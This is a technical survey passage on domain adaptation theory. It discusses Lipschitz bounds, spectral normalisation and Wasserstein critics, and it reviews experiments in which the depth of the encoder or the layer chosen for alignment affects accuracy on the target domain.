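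Stojanov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning*, argue for a richer encoder. When the supports of the domains overlap, they reason, an encoder that treats both domains alike may be unsuitable, because it must give an input common to both the same features in both. Their encoder therefore takes information about the domain as an additional input. On its own, this would add the freedom that Shu and colleagues warn about. Stojanov and colleagues limit that freedom by assuming that the causal mechanisms generating the data change as little as possible from one domain to the other. They report gains on synthetic and real data.

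### Encoder size as a sampling cost

Encoder size also enters many bounds in a more familiar way, through the error of estimating quantities from finite samples. Zhao and colleagues' upper bound includes the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the given sample. For ordinary classes of bounded size, this term shrinks as the samples grow. Chuang and colleagues' embedding complexity term doesn't, because it is a property of the two distributions and the class. In the variable-selection example, even infinitely many unlabelled target inputs would not determine whether to choose $x_1$ or $x_2$.

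Most recent theory concerns the error from finite samples or other matters. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists extensions of Ben-David and colleagues' bound to many classes, regression, shifts in label proportions, the Wasserstein distance and classification margins. Its own analysis starts from information theory and the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any classifier can reach.

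*Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) proves a bound on the gap between training and test error that depends on the encoder but not on the classification head, and uses it to justify penalizing only the complexity of the features. The bound assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover an encoder that swaps classes on a shifted domain.

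*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart for domain adaptation. It analyses norm-limited encoders and domain classifiers trained with a domain-adversarial loss and a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of related examples together and pushes others apart. The error from the domain-adversarial part depends jointly on the encoder class and the domain-classifier class, so enlarging either network can increase the pretraining error. The analysis also includes an approximation error, which arises when a class is too small to contain a good solution. Tightening the limit on the encoder can therefore reduce the first error but increase the second.

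## Lipschitz constants and weight norms in theory and in training

To cap an encoder's Lipschitz constant during training, a program needs a quantity it can compute at every step. Most methods use the layers' spectral norms, because their product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

### The product of the spectral norms

If one function stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and a second by at most $L_2$, two inputs that pass through both end up at most $L_1L_2$ times as far apart as they began. A plain neural network is a chain of this kind. Linear layers alternate with activation functions, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, give the same value for most other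 activation functions and for max-pooling. Only the linear layers are left to contribute, and for a network $g$ with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$

$$L(g) \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm.

Scaman and Virmaux extend the rule to networks with branches. When two branches are summed, their constants add. A residual block outputs $x + r(x)$, so its constant is at most 1 plus that of $r$. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so even if every $r$ has a constant of 1, the rule's bound for the chain of blocks is $2^{16} = 65{,}536$.

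That figure is almost certainly far above the true Lipschitz constant, because the product is exact only if each layer maps its most stretched direction onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the earlier matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, whose spectral norm is 6.71, is followed by a ReLU and a second layer with the single row $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$, whose spectral norm is 1. The product is 6.71, but the first layer stretches the direction $(1,1)$ most and sends it to $(3,9)$, which the second layer maps to zero.

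The exact constant of this small network is easy to find, because a ReLU network is linear within each region where the same hidden units are on. The slope is 2.24 where both units are on, 2.85 where only the first is on, 2.02 where only the second is on, and 0 elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these, 2.85, which is less than half the product.

The gap between a network's true Lipschitz constant and the product of its layers' spectral norms grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux consider layers whose largest singular value is much larger than the others and whose most stretched directions are random. Each activation layer then lowers the true constant by a factor of about $\pi$ relative to the product, or nearly 100 in total for five linear layers. Trained layers are not random, so Scaman and Virmaux present this as the most one can hope to gain from a better estimate. Because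 of this gap, capping the product during training also rules out many functions whose true constant is well under the cap.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Checking every pattern of active units works for two hidden units, but 100 hidden units can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show that it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. Their result applies when distance is measured by the sum of the absolute coordinate differences or by the largest one.

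*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time needed to compute a two-layer network's Lipschitz constant exactly must grow roughly like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. This makes a fast exact method unlikely even for networks with few inputs, and a digit image has 784 or more.

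These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces the exact problem with a convex one that standard solvers can handle. Its upper bounds almost equal the true constant for networks trained on MNIST. However, Chen and Xia (2026) write in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the constants of large models such as ResNet-50 and Transformers remain difficult to analyse. Training methods therefore mostly control the layers one at a time.

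### Spectral normalisation

The standard way to do this comes from *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a discriminator that tries to recognise generated images, and the paper uses spectral normalisation to limit the discriminator. The same procedure works on any layer. For each weight matrix $W$, the program stores a vector $u$, initialised at random, and at every training step it does the following:

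1. It runs one round of power iteration: $v \leftarrow W^\top u / \|W^\top u\|$, then $u \leftarrow Wv/\|Wv\|$.
2. It estimates the spectral norm as $\sigma = u^\top W v$ and divides, $\bar W = W/\sigma$.
3. It runs the network with $\bar W$ in place of $W$, and applies the gradient step to $W$.

Power iteration works because repeatedly multiplying by $W^\top W$ makes the direction that $W$ stretches most dominate. With the matrix above and $u = (1,0)$, the first three rounds give estimates of 5, 6.67 and 6.708, and the true value is 6.708. Each round shrinks the weaker direction relative to the stronger one by a factor of 9, the ratio of the squared singular values 45 and 5. Since $W$ changes little between training steps and each step starts from the previous $u$, one round per step keeps the estimate close. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so a normalised layer may have a norm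 slightly above 1.

The division reduces how much the matrix stretches every direction. The matrix stretches $(1,-1)$ by 2.24 before normalisation, but shrinks it to a third of its length afterwards. Five such layers in line could shrink that direction to 1/243 of its length, so differences that the predictor needs may become very small. One remedy is a looser cap, and the algorithm in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) lets the user set the upper limit $c$. With $c = 1.5$, a five-layer encoder can have a Lipschitz constant of up to about 7.6.

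A convolutional layer is also a matrix multiplication, but the matrix is huge. A layer that applies 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to a 28-by-28 image has 288 weights, while its matrix $W$ has 784 columns and 25,088 rows. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) avoids writing out $W$ by using the convolution itself for $Wv$ and the transposed convolution for $W^\top u$. Scaman and Virmaux get both multiplications from automatic differentiation, since the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wx\|^2$ is $W^\top W x$. Normalising the 3-by-3 filters as if they were the matrix would give a different norm.

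### Gradient penalties and the Wasserstein critic

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows when the function is steep at sampled points, without constraining the weights directly. It is a looser limit than spectral normalisation because it does not restrict the function between those points. It also takes more computation for an encoder, which has many outputs, so its slope at a point is a matrix.

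In domain adaptation the best-known gradient penalty is the one of Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*. They replace DANN's domain classifier with a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target features. If one thinks of the source features as a heap of sand, this is the smallest average distance over which one must move the sand to give it the shape of the target features. An equivalent formula is

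$$W_1(p_S^g, p_T^g) = \sup_{\|w\|_L \le 1} \Big(\mathbb E_{z\sim p_S^g}[w(z)] - \mathbb E_{z\sim p_T^g}[w(z)]\Big),$$

where the supremum runs over critics $w$ with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The cap is part of the definition. Without it, multiplying a critic by 10 would multiply the estimate by 10, and the supremum would be infinite whenever the domains differ at all.

To enforce the cap, Shen and colleagues add the penalty $(\|\nabla w(z)\| - 1)^2$ at source features, at target features and at random points on the lines between them. They weight it by 10 and train the critic for five steps before each encoder step. During the encoder step they set the weight to 0, because the penalty "should not guide the representation learning process", so the encoder is as unconstrained as in DANN. On twelve transfers between kinds of Amazon product review, they report an average accuracy of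 82.43%, against 80.74% for DANN. Since a domain classifier that separates the domains perfectly gives the encoder almost no gradient, this result is evidence about the choice of distance and the quality of its gradients, but not for limiting the encoder.

The free encoder can even lower the Wasserstein distance without aligning anything, by shrinking its features while the predictor's weights grow to compensate.

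### Target-risk bounds with a Lipschitz constant

Shen and colleagues also prove a bound on the target risk. A model $h$ now outputs a score between 0 and 1, and its risk is the average absolute difference between the score and the true label. Suppose that every model in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$. Then

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + 2K\,W_1(p_S,p_T) + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the best joint risk in the class. The proof follows the one for the Ben-David bound, with a different way to compare the domains. The gap between two $K$-Lipschitz models, $|h(x)-h'(x)|$, changes by at most $2K$ per unit of distance. Moving the source inputs onto the target inputs costs $W_1$ on average, so the average gap changes by at most $2K\,W_1$.

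You, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Domain Adaptation via Theory-Grounded Spectral Regularization*, split the constant between encoder and predictor. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Propagation for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*, restate the result with $K_f$ for the encoder (their $f$ stands for feature extractor) and $K_c$ for the predictor, or classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ labelled source examples,

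$$R_T(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + 2K_fK_c\,W_1(p_S,p_T) + \sqrt{\tfrac{4D}{n}\log\tfrac{en}{D} + \tfrac1n\log\tfrac1\delta} + \omega .$$

Here $\hat R_S$ is the risk on the training sample, and $D$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many points the class can fit in arbitrary patterns. The joint error $\omega$ is the lowest sum of source and target risk among models that satisfy both limits.

The sampling term alone can make the bound uninformative, because risk cannot exceed 1. With 60,000 labelled images and a pseudo-dimension of 10,000, which is small for a neural network, the term is 1.36. What follows assumes that the sample is large enough to ignore this term.

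The distance $W_1(p_S,p_T)$ is now between inputs, so training cannot change it. An encoder stretches distances by at most a factor of $K_f$, so the distance between the domains' features is at most $K_f$ times the distance between their inputs. An encoder that matches the two domains perfectly has a feature distance of 0, yet this bound is no better for it than for any other encoder with the same $K_f$. The practitioner can control only the product $K_fK_c$. Lowering it shrinks the distance term but raises $\omega$, because fewer models qualify. You et al. describe this as a trade-off between domain divergence and discriminability.

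Both groups apply the bound to graphs, where an input is a network of nodes with attributes. Two graphs can differ in their edges or in their node attributes, and You and colleagues derive a Lipschitz constant for the encoder with one part for each. They penalise the encoder's sensitivity to edges when the node attributes predict the label across domains, and its sensitivity to node attributes when the edges do. This penalty uses knowledge about the shift, which a single cap on the Lipschitz constant cannot do.

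Liu and colleagues conclude from a related calculation that layers with trainable weights do not affect the Lipschitz constant $K_f$, and they recommend using only one such layer. The calculation assumes that every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, so these layers can't raise $K_f$. Ordinary training does not guarantee this bound.

### A worked example with four points

In one example, the source domain has class 0 at $(0,0)$ and class 1 at $(0.5,0)$, with equal probability. The target domain is the source shifted by 0.3 in the second coordinate, so $W_1 = 0.3$. The encoder is the identity and the predictor outputs twice the first coordinate, so on both domains the scores are 0 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, and both risks are 0. The Lipschitz constants are $K_f = 1$ for the encoder and $K_c = 2$ for the predictor.

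Dividing the features by 10 and multiplying the predictor's weights by 10 changes the constants to 0.1 and 20, but leaves their product and every prediction the same. As in the square of clusters, a cap on the encoder's constant alone restricts nothing if the predictor's weights can grow to compensate.

The product must be at least 2 for the model to score the two classes 0 and 1, because the score must change by 1 over a distance of 0.5. The distance term is then $2 \times 2 \times 0.3 = 1.2$. The risk can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, although the true target risk is 0. A smaller product doesn't help. If it is $2s$ with $s < 1$, the scores of the two classes differ by at most $s$, so the source risk is at least $(1-s)/2$ and the joint error at least $1-s$. Adding the distance term of $1.2s$ gives at least $1.5 - 0.3s$, which is above 1.2 for every $s < 1$.

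Only part of the problem comes from the proof. A model with a constant of 2 can assign scores of 0 and 1 to the source points and 0.6 and 0.4 to the corresponding target points. With a threshold at ½, it classifies every source input correctly and every target input incorrectly. So at this distance, the constant and the source risk alone cannot guarantee correct target labels. If the target had moved up by only 0.2, its scores could differ from the source scores by at most 0.4, and every target point would fall on the right side of the threshold. A Lipschitz limit can therefore rule out a swap of classes when the shift is less than half the distance between the classes, provided that the limit covers the whole model and is tight enough.

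Digits are far from meeting that condition in pixel space. Suppose, to simplify, that MNIST pixels are either black or white (0 or 1) and that the photograph behind each digit is a uniform grey of brightness 0.3. An MNIST-M image then has the value 0.3 off the ink and 0.7 on it, so each of its 2,352 colour values is 0.3 from the nearer of 0 and 1. The image is $0.3\sqrt{2352} \approx 14.5$ from its original, and no other black-and-white image is nearer. A 3 and an 8 that differ in 40 pixels are $\sqrt{120} \approx 11$ apart, so the distance term for telling them apart is about 2.7. It would fall below 1 only if they differed in more than 280 of the 784 pixels.

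Applying Shen and colleagues' bound to the features instead lets alignment reduce the distance, but $\lambda$ then depends on the encoder and has the same drawback as $\lambda_{\mathcal F}(g)$ in the Ben-David bound.

### Where the labels enter

Newer bounds drop the factor 2 and handle the labels differently. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that the loss is $\beta$-Lipschitz in the input and the label together. The gap between target and source risk is then at most $\beta$ times the Wasserstein distance between the source and target joint distributions of inputs and labels. This bound has no joint-error term, but the distance now depends on the target labels.

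Chen and Xia separate the two. They compute an optimal transport from source inputs to target inputs, with a small randomness term that makes the pairing unique, and measure how much the labels differ between paired inputs. For absolute loss, the target risk is at most the source risk, plus the model's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the domains, plus the label difference. In the example with four points, each source point moves straight up to a target point with the same label, so the label difference is 0. The bound is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, exactly the risk of the model that scores the target points 0.6 and 0.4. The bound still permits an error rate of 100%, because a score that is off by 0.6 is on the wrong side of the threshold.

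The distance between domains is also hard to estimate from samples. In high dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, so the usual estimate is too high. Chen and Xia note that the excess falls only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions. In 70 dimensions, halving it would take about $10^{21}$ times as much data. They correct for the excess by splitting each domain's sample in half and subtracting the distance between halves of the same domain.

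With this correction, and with target labels to measure the label difference, they followed networks through training on two multi-domain benchmarks. On ColoredMNIST, where the colours of the digits shift between domains, the bound tracked the test error well. On PACS, which contains images of objects in different visual styles, the bound was much looser but moved in the same direction as the test error within each run. For both benchmarks they treated the encoder's output as the input space, so they needed only the Lipschitz constant of the final linear layer. The results support using the bound as a diagnostic for given features, but they don't show whether capping the encoder would have produced better features.

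### Norm-based capacity bounds

Weight norms have a second line of theory behind them, about how many examples a network needs in order to learn. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bound the test error of a classifier whose training and test data come from the same distribution. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. For any $\gamma > 0$, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus a term that, apart from logarithms and a small correction for chance, is of the order

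$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|W_i\|_2\;\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{\|W_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

$B$ is the typical length of an input, and $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W$. The $M_i$ are reference matrices, such as the initial weights, that one must fix before seeing the data. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of weights, so a very wide network can have a small bound if its layers have small spectral norms and have not moved far from their starting points. This is the theoretical reason for penalising the distance from pretrained weights as well as the size of the weights.

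The product of spectral norms matters only relative to the margin. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies both the product and every margin by 32, so their ratio stays the same. Shifting a factor of 10 from the encoder to the predictor also leaves the ratio unchanged, but it can change the sum of squared weights, which ordinary weight decay penalises. When a fixed product is split between two layers, the sum of squares is smallest if the layers have equal norms, so weight decay on the whole network still limits the product. Weight decay on the encoder alone does not, because the predictor's weights can grow to compensate.

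Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) later reached a similar bound by a PAC-Bayesian argument, which measures how far the trained weights can move without changing the predictions. In *Size-independent sample complexity of neural networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) proved a bound that grows with the product of the Frobenius norms times the square root of the depth. The square root replaced a factor in earlier results that doubled with every layer.

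For networks of ordinary size, these bounds are usually far above 1. Like the Rademacher term in Zhao and colleagues' bound, they also cover only errors that vanish as the samples grow, which excludes a swap of classes.

### A norm budget that grows with the sample

*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (October 2026) is the most recent analysis of norm limits in adaptation. Jiao and colleagues measure each layer by its maximum row sum, the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 9 for the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$. They define the network's norm as the product of the layer norms, counting any hidden layer below 1 as 1, and require it to stay within a budget. Reducing a hidden layer's norm below 1 therefore does not lower the network's norm.

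Write $B_g$ for the encoder's budget, $B_d$ for the domain classifier's, $n$ for the number of unlabelled images, $p$ for the number of inputs and $q$ for the number of features. Leaving out constants and factors that depend on depth and on $q$, and assuming that the ideal functions are merely bounded and Lipschitz, the excess error of pretraining is at most about

$$\frac{B_g + B_gB_d}{\sqrt n} + B_g^{-1/(p+1)} + B_d^{-1/(q+1)} .$$

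The first part is the estimation error, and the other two are the approximation errors of networks that are too constrained. The best budget balances estimation error against approximation error, so it grows with the sample size. For colour images of 28 by 28 pixels and 128 features, the formula gives an encoder budget that grows like $n^{0.47}$, so a hundred times as many images would raise it about ninefold. The required width grows almost in proportion to the budget. This theory therefore supports keeping the weights moderate for the amount of data, rather than using a small encoder or a fixed cap.

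With the same numbers, the error bound also falls extremely slowly, like $n^{-1/4966}$, so a hundred times as many images would lower it by about 0.1%. It would fall faster if the ideal functions were smoother.

An assumption about the features matters more for class swaps. Jiao and colleagues assume that source and target features have the same distribution, and that the label depends on the features in the same way in both domains. Every predictor then has the same risk in both domains. In Johansson and colleagues' square, the assumption holds for the good encoder, which keeps $x_2$, and fails for the bad one, which keeps $x_1$. The theorem therefore covers only the good encoder, and it gives no reason to think that limiting the weight norms would lead training to that encoder.

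### Smooth fitting needs many parameters

Limits on size and limits on smoothness sound like two versions of one idea, but they can pull against each other. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ input dimensions, and fits them better than the noise should allow. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, and apart from constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

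$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples somehow, but to fit them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The argument assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere do. Under this condition, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant over most of the space. The chance that one such fixed function matches the random noise in $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-c\,nd/L^2}$, for some constant $c$. After rounding, a model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ different functions, ignoring a logarithm in the exponent. One of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least of the order of $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

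For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is 47 million. If the unknown constants in the bound are set to 1, a network with a million parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 6.9 to fit the noise, and one with 100,000 parameters needs at least about 21.7. A cap of 10 would therefore rule out fitting the noise in the smaller network but not in the larger one. The actual thresholds are probably much lower, because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

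The theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. MNIST has few wrong labels, and the bound does not apply to a network that leaves them unfitted, which may be the desired effect of limiting complexity. The theorem also concerns the whole model, so a small encoder can be combined with a large predictor. Still, a practitioner who shortens or narrows an encoder while tightening its Lipschitz cap may find that the source error rises, and would then have to loosen one of the limits or accept that some source labels stay unfitted.

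## Experiments that vary encoder depth

Of the limits on an encoder, depth is the easiest to test. In 2018, Shu and colleagues aligned one network at different layers, and in 2019, Chuang and colleagues also varied the number of layers.

### One network aligned at eight different layers

Shu and colleagues' digit network has nine convolutional layers in three groups of three. Each of the first two groups is followed by max-pooling, dropout (which switches off random features during training) and a layer that adds Gaussian noise. The third group is followed by global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image, and then the output layer. Shu and colleagues trained DANN to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, attaching the domain classifier to each of the last eight layers in turn. They count layers back from the output, so L−0 is the output layer and L−7 is the second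 max-pooling layer.

To measure the latent divergence, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the domain from the features of the aligned layer. The classifier's performance gives a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions, since a linear classifier may miss some differences. In natural logarithms, which their loss uses, this divergence is 0 when the distributions coincide and about 0.69 when they do not overlap.

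They repeated the experiment with VADA, their regularised model. VADA adds two penalties to DANN, one on uncertain predictions for target images and one on predictions that change when an image changes slightly. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Aligned layer | Convolutions in the encoder | DANN divergence | DANN source accuracy | DANN target accuracy | VADA divergence | VADA source accuracy | VADA target accuracy |
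|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L−7, max-pooling | 6 | 0.644 | 99.0 | 52.5 | 0.608 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| L−6, dropout | 6 | 0.486 | 99.2 | 60.3 | 0.509 | 99.3 | 70.4 |
| L−5, noise | 6 | 0.235 | 99.3 | 57.9 | 0.244 | 99.4 | 73.3 |
| L−4, convolution | 7 | 0.012 | 97.0 | 40.0 | 0.020 | 96.8 | 61.5 |
| L−3, convolution | 8 | 0.036 | 94.8 | 33.8 | 0.034 | 67.8 | 37.1 |
| L−2, convolution | 9 | 0.353 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 0.383 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
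| L−1, average pooling | 9 | 0.002 | 98.6 | 35.0 | 0.007 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| L−0, output | 9 | 0.001 | 78.0 | 24.7 | 0.001 | 24.9 | 18.4 |

At L−4, DANN nearly met its objective. Source accuracy was 97.0%, and the logistic regression could barely separate the domains. But target accuracy was 40.0%, slightly below the 40.9% of a source-only model. Two layers earlier, at L−6, the divergence was forty times as large and target accuracy was 60.3%. The most extreme case was L−1, where source accuracy was 98.6%, the divergence was 0.002 and target accuracy was only 35.0%.

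Layers L−7 to L−5 contain no weights, so the encoder has the same six convolutions in the first three rows. The step from L−5 to L−4 adds a single convolution, and DANN loses 17.9 points. The spread within the first three rows, from 52.5% to 60.3%, can't come from the capacity of the encoder. It may come from the dropout and the noise, or from chance, since the table has one figure per setting. Elsewhere in the paper, DANN aligned at L−5 reaches 60.6% instead of 57.9%, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the 17.9-point drop is probably real.

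Unequal class proportions explain only a small part of the loss. The digit frequencies in the MNIST and SVHN training sets differ by about 14 points in total variation, so if an encoder matched the features perfectly, the errors on the two domains would add up to at least 14%, but DANN's target error at L−1 was 65%.

VADA did much better than DANN at L−4, with 61.5% target accuracy at a similarly small divergence. Shu and colleagues remark that, with this regularisation, the combination of low divergence and high source accuracy seems to be more strongly associated with good adaptation. Only one row supports this, because VADA achieved both at no layer other than L−4. VADA also lost 11.8 points between L−5 and L−4, so regularisation reduced the harm from the extra convolution but did not eliminate it.

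Several runs failed to train. DANN reached 16.4% source accuracy at L−2, where guessing gives about 10%, and Shu and colleagues describe L−2 and L−0 as unstable. VADA also failed at L−1, with 12.0% source accuracy, and trained poorly at L−3. An encoder that ends at L−2 has the same weights as one that ends at L−1, where DANN trained well, so capacity does not explain the failure at L−2. Aligning late in a network can make training fail, and the rows where this happened are not evidence for or against class swaps.

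### Adding layers to the encoder

Chuang and colleagues trained DANN five times in every setting, used a validation set from the source domain to decide when to stop training, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the target error. They increased the adaptation weight $\alpha$ during training on the usual schedule, up to 1 on Amazon reviews and Office-31 and 0.1 on digits.

| Data | Transfers | Encoder in the depth sweep | Predictor in the depth sweep | Total layers when only the division varies |
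|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | books to kitchen and back, books to DVDs and back | fully connected, 128 units per layer | 4 layers | 8 |
| Digits | MNIST to MNIST-M | 2 convolutions plus 1 to 6 more | fixed | 7 |
| Digits | SVHN to MNIST | 2 convolutions plus 1 to 24 more | fixed | 26 |
| Office-31 | Amazon to webcam and back, Amazon to DSLR and back | fully connected, 256 units per layer, on ResNet-50 features | 2 layers | 14 |

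In each case, the target error first fell and then rose as they added layers to the encoder. They report the size of the rise only for the digit tasks. Compared with the best depth, the error increased by 19.8% on MNIST to MNIST-M and by 8.8% on SVHN to MNIST.

Chuang and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If the best error were 10%, a rise of 19.8 points would take it to 29.8%, while a relative rise of 19.8% would take it to about 12%. Percentage points seem more likely. In the 2020 version of the paper, Chuang and colleagues call the figure a performance drop and contrast it with a change of 0.9% that they consider negligible. Shu and colleagues also saw a loss of similar size, 17.9 points, from one extra convolution. If the changes were relative, the case for limiting depth would be much weaker.

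The two digit transfers tolerate different encoder depths. On MNIST to MNIST-M, an encoder of at most eight convolutions was enough to cause the larger rise, while on SVHN to MNIST the encoders had up to 26. So a depth that suits one pair of domains can be harmful for another.

Chuang and colleagues also varied the encoder's width by multiplying the number of features in every hidden layer by a common ratio. This changed the target error far less than varying the depth did, even though doubling the width of a stack of convolutional layers roughly quadruples its weights, while doubling its depth only doubles them. The effect of depth therefore does not seem to come from the number of weights, and limiting parameters would be a poor substitute for limiting depth.

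Predictor depth mattered even less. On MNIST to MNIST-M, with the encoder fixed at four layers, adding one to seven convolutions to the predictor lowered the target error by 0.9%.

### Moving the domain classifier in a network of fixed depth

The sweeps above change the depth of both the encoder and the whole network. Chuang and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of layers and changed only the position of the domain classifier. Their monotonicity result does not determine whether the best split between encoder and predictor is at an intermediate layer.

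In the experiments, an intermediate division of the layers between encoder and predictor usually gave the lowest error, with U-shaped error curves on reviews, digits and Office-31. The gap between the best and the worst division reached 19.5% on MNIST to MNIST-M and 10.4% on SVHN to MNIST, though it is again unclear whether these are percentage points. These gaps are about as large as those in the depth sweeps, although every division trains a network with the same layers.

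The left side of the U has a different cause from the right. When the domain classifier is attached to an early layer, the encoder is too simple to align the domains. The first rows of Shu and colleagues' table seem to fit this explanation, with divergences near the maximum. Their DANN still beat the source-only model by at least 11 points in those rows, so incomplete alignment did much less harm than alignment by an encoder with one more convolution.

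### Aligning many layers at once

Only the smallest of the layer-specific bounds matters, and Chuang and colleagues use this to avoid choosing a division. Their method, multilayer divergence minimisation (MDM), solves

$$\min_{h}\; R_S(h) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal L}\alpha_i\, d\big(p_S^{g_i},\, p_T^{g_i}\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the encoder made of the first $i$ layers and $\mathcal L$ is the set of layers to align. With DANN, each layer in $\mathcal L$ gets its own domain classifier, and the encoder's update adds up their reversed gradients. Earlier methods had aligned several layers near the output. MDM extends this to nearly the whole network.

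Chuang and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. First, if the lower layers are aligned, at least one of the bounds has both a small latent divergence and a simple encoder. Second, early alignment restricts the layers above, which have less to rearrange because the features they receive are already similar across the two domains. The second reason is informal, because the embedding complexity term depends on the class of encoders and not on the encoder that training selects. Making it exact would require restricting the class to encoders whose lower layers are aligned.

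The experiments used three schemes for the weights $\alpha_i$: the same weight at every layer, weights that decrease linearly with depth, and weights that decrease exponentially. The decreasing schemes emphasize alignment in the early layers, where the encoder is still simple. MDM aligned all the intermediate layers on reviews, and every fourth convolution on SVHN to MNIST to save computation.

| Transfers | MDM compared with the best single division |
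|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | about equal, with all three weightings |
| SVHN to MNIST | about equal, with all three weightings |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | better, with all three weightings |
| Office-31 | about equal on most transfers, slightly worse from DSLR to Amazon |

The best single division is a demanding comparison because finding it requires target labels. MDM came close to it without them, but needed an extra domain classifier for each aligned layer. This is also evidence that the trouble was not simply that deep networks are hard to train adversarially, since adding several more adversaries should then have made matters worse. The 2020 paper drops MDM and instead estimates the best division from unlabelled target data.

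### Other explanations for the U-shape

A rise in target error with depth fits the theory of swapped classes, but it has other possible causes, most obviously that deep networks are harder to optimise. Chuang and colleagues' added layers have no skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer and make deep networks easier to train. Their networks for the reviews data also lack batch normalisation. For Office-31, the 2019 description of the encoder includes batch normalisation but the 2020 one doesn't, so it is unclear whether the networks behind the curves used it.

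If the deeper networks fail to train, their source error should rise too. In 2020, Chuang and colleagues plotted the source error on MNIST against encoder depth and found it "much less affected" than the target error. The deeper encoders had evidently learned to classify MNIST, which rules out a general failure to train. The test is otherwise weak, because MNIST is so easy that a badly trained network can still do well on it. The source error is also little evidence of whether the adversarial training between the encoder and the domain classifier worked, since that can fail while the source loss stays low.

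The predictor experiment is a better control. On MNIST to MNIST-M, Chuang and colleagues added the same kind of layer to the predictor as to the encoder (3-by-3 convolutions with 128 filters, batch normalisation and a ReLU). Adding seven of these layers to the predictor, above the domain classifier, did no harm, whereas adding at most six to the encoder, below it, raised the error by 19.8%. If total depth were the problem, the layers should have hurt in both places. They report this control only for MNIST to MNIST-M, so optimisation trouble could still explain part of the rise in error on reviews and Office-31.

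Two features of the design may exaggerate the rise. Chuang and colleagues kept the learning rate, the number of epochs and the largest value of $\alpha$ the same at every depth. A deeper encoder can align the domains more aggressively at the same $\alpha$, so retuning $\alpha$ at each depth might reduce the rise. They also stopped training according to source error, which stays flat while the target error climbs. Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy peak early, so a stopping rule that tracked target error might flatten the right side of the U.

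A third possibility is that extra layers make features transfer worse even without any alignment. The natural control would be to train a source-only model at every depth, but Chuang and colleagues don't mention any such models in their discussion of the depth sweeps. Research on frozen networks gives some idea of the results to expect.

### Where frozen networks keep features that transfer

These studies use linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the features of one layer while the network's weights stay fixed. A probe's accuracy measures how close the classes are to being linearly separable in that layer's features.

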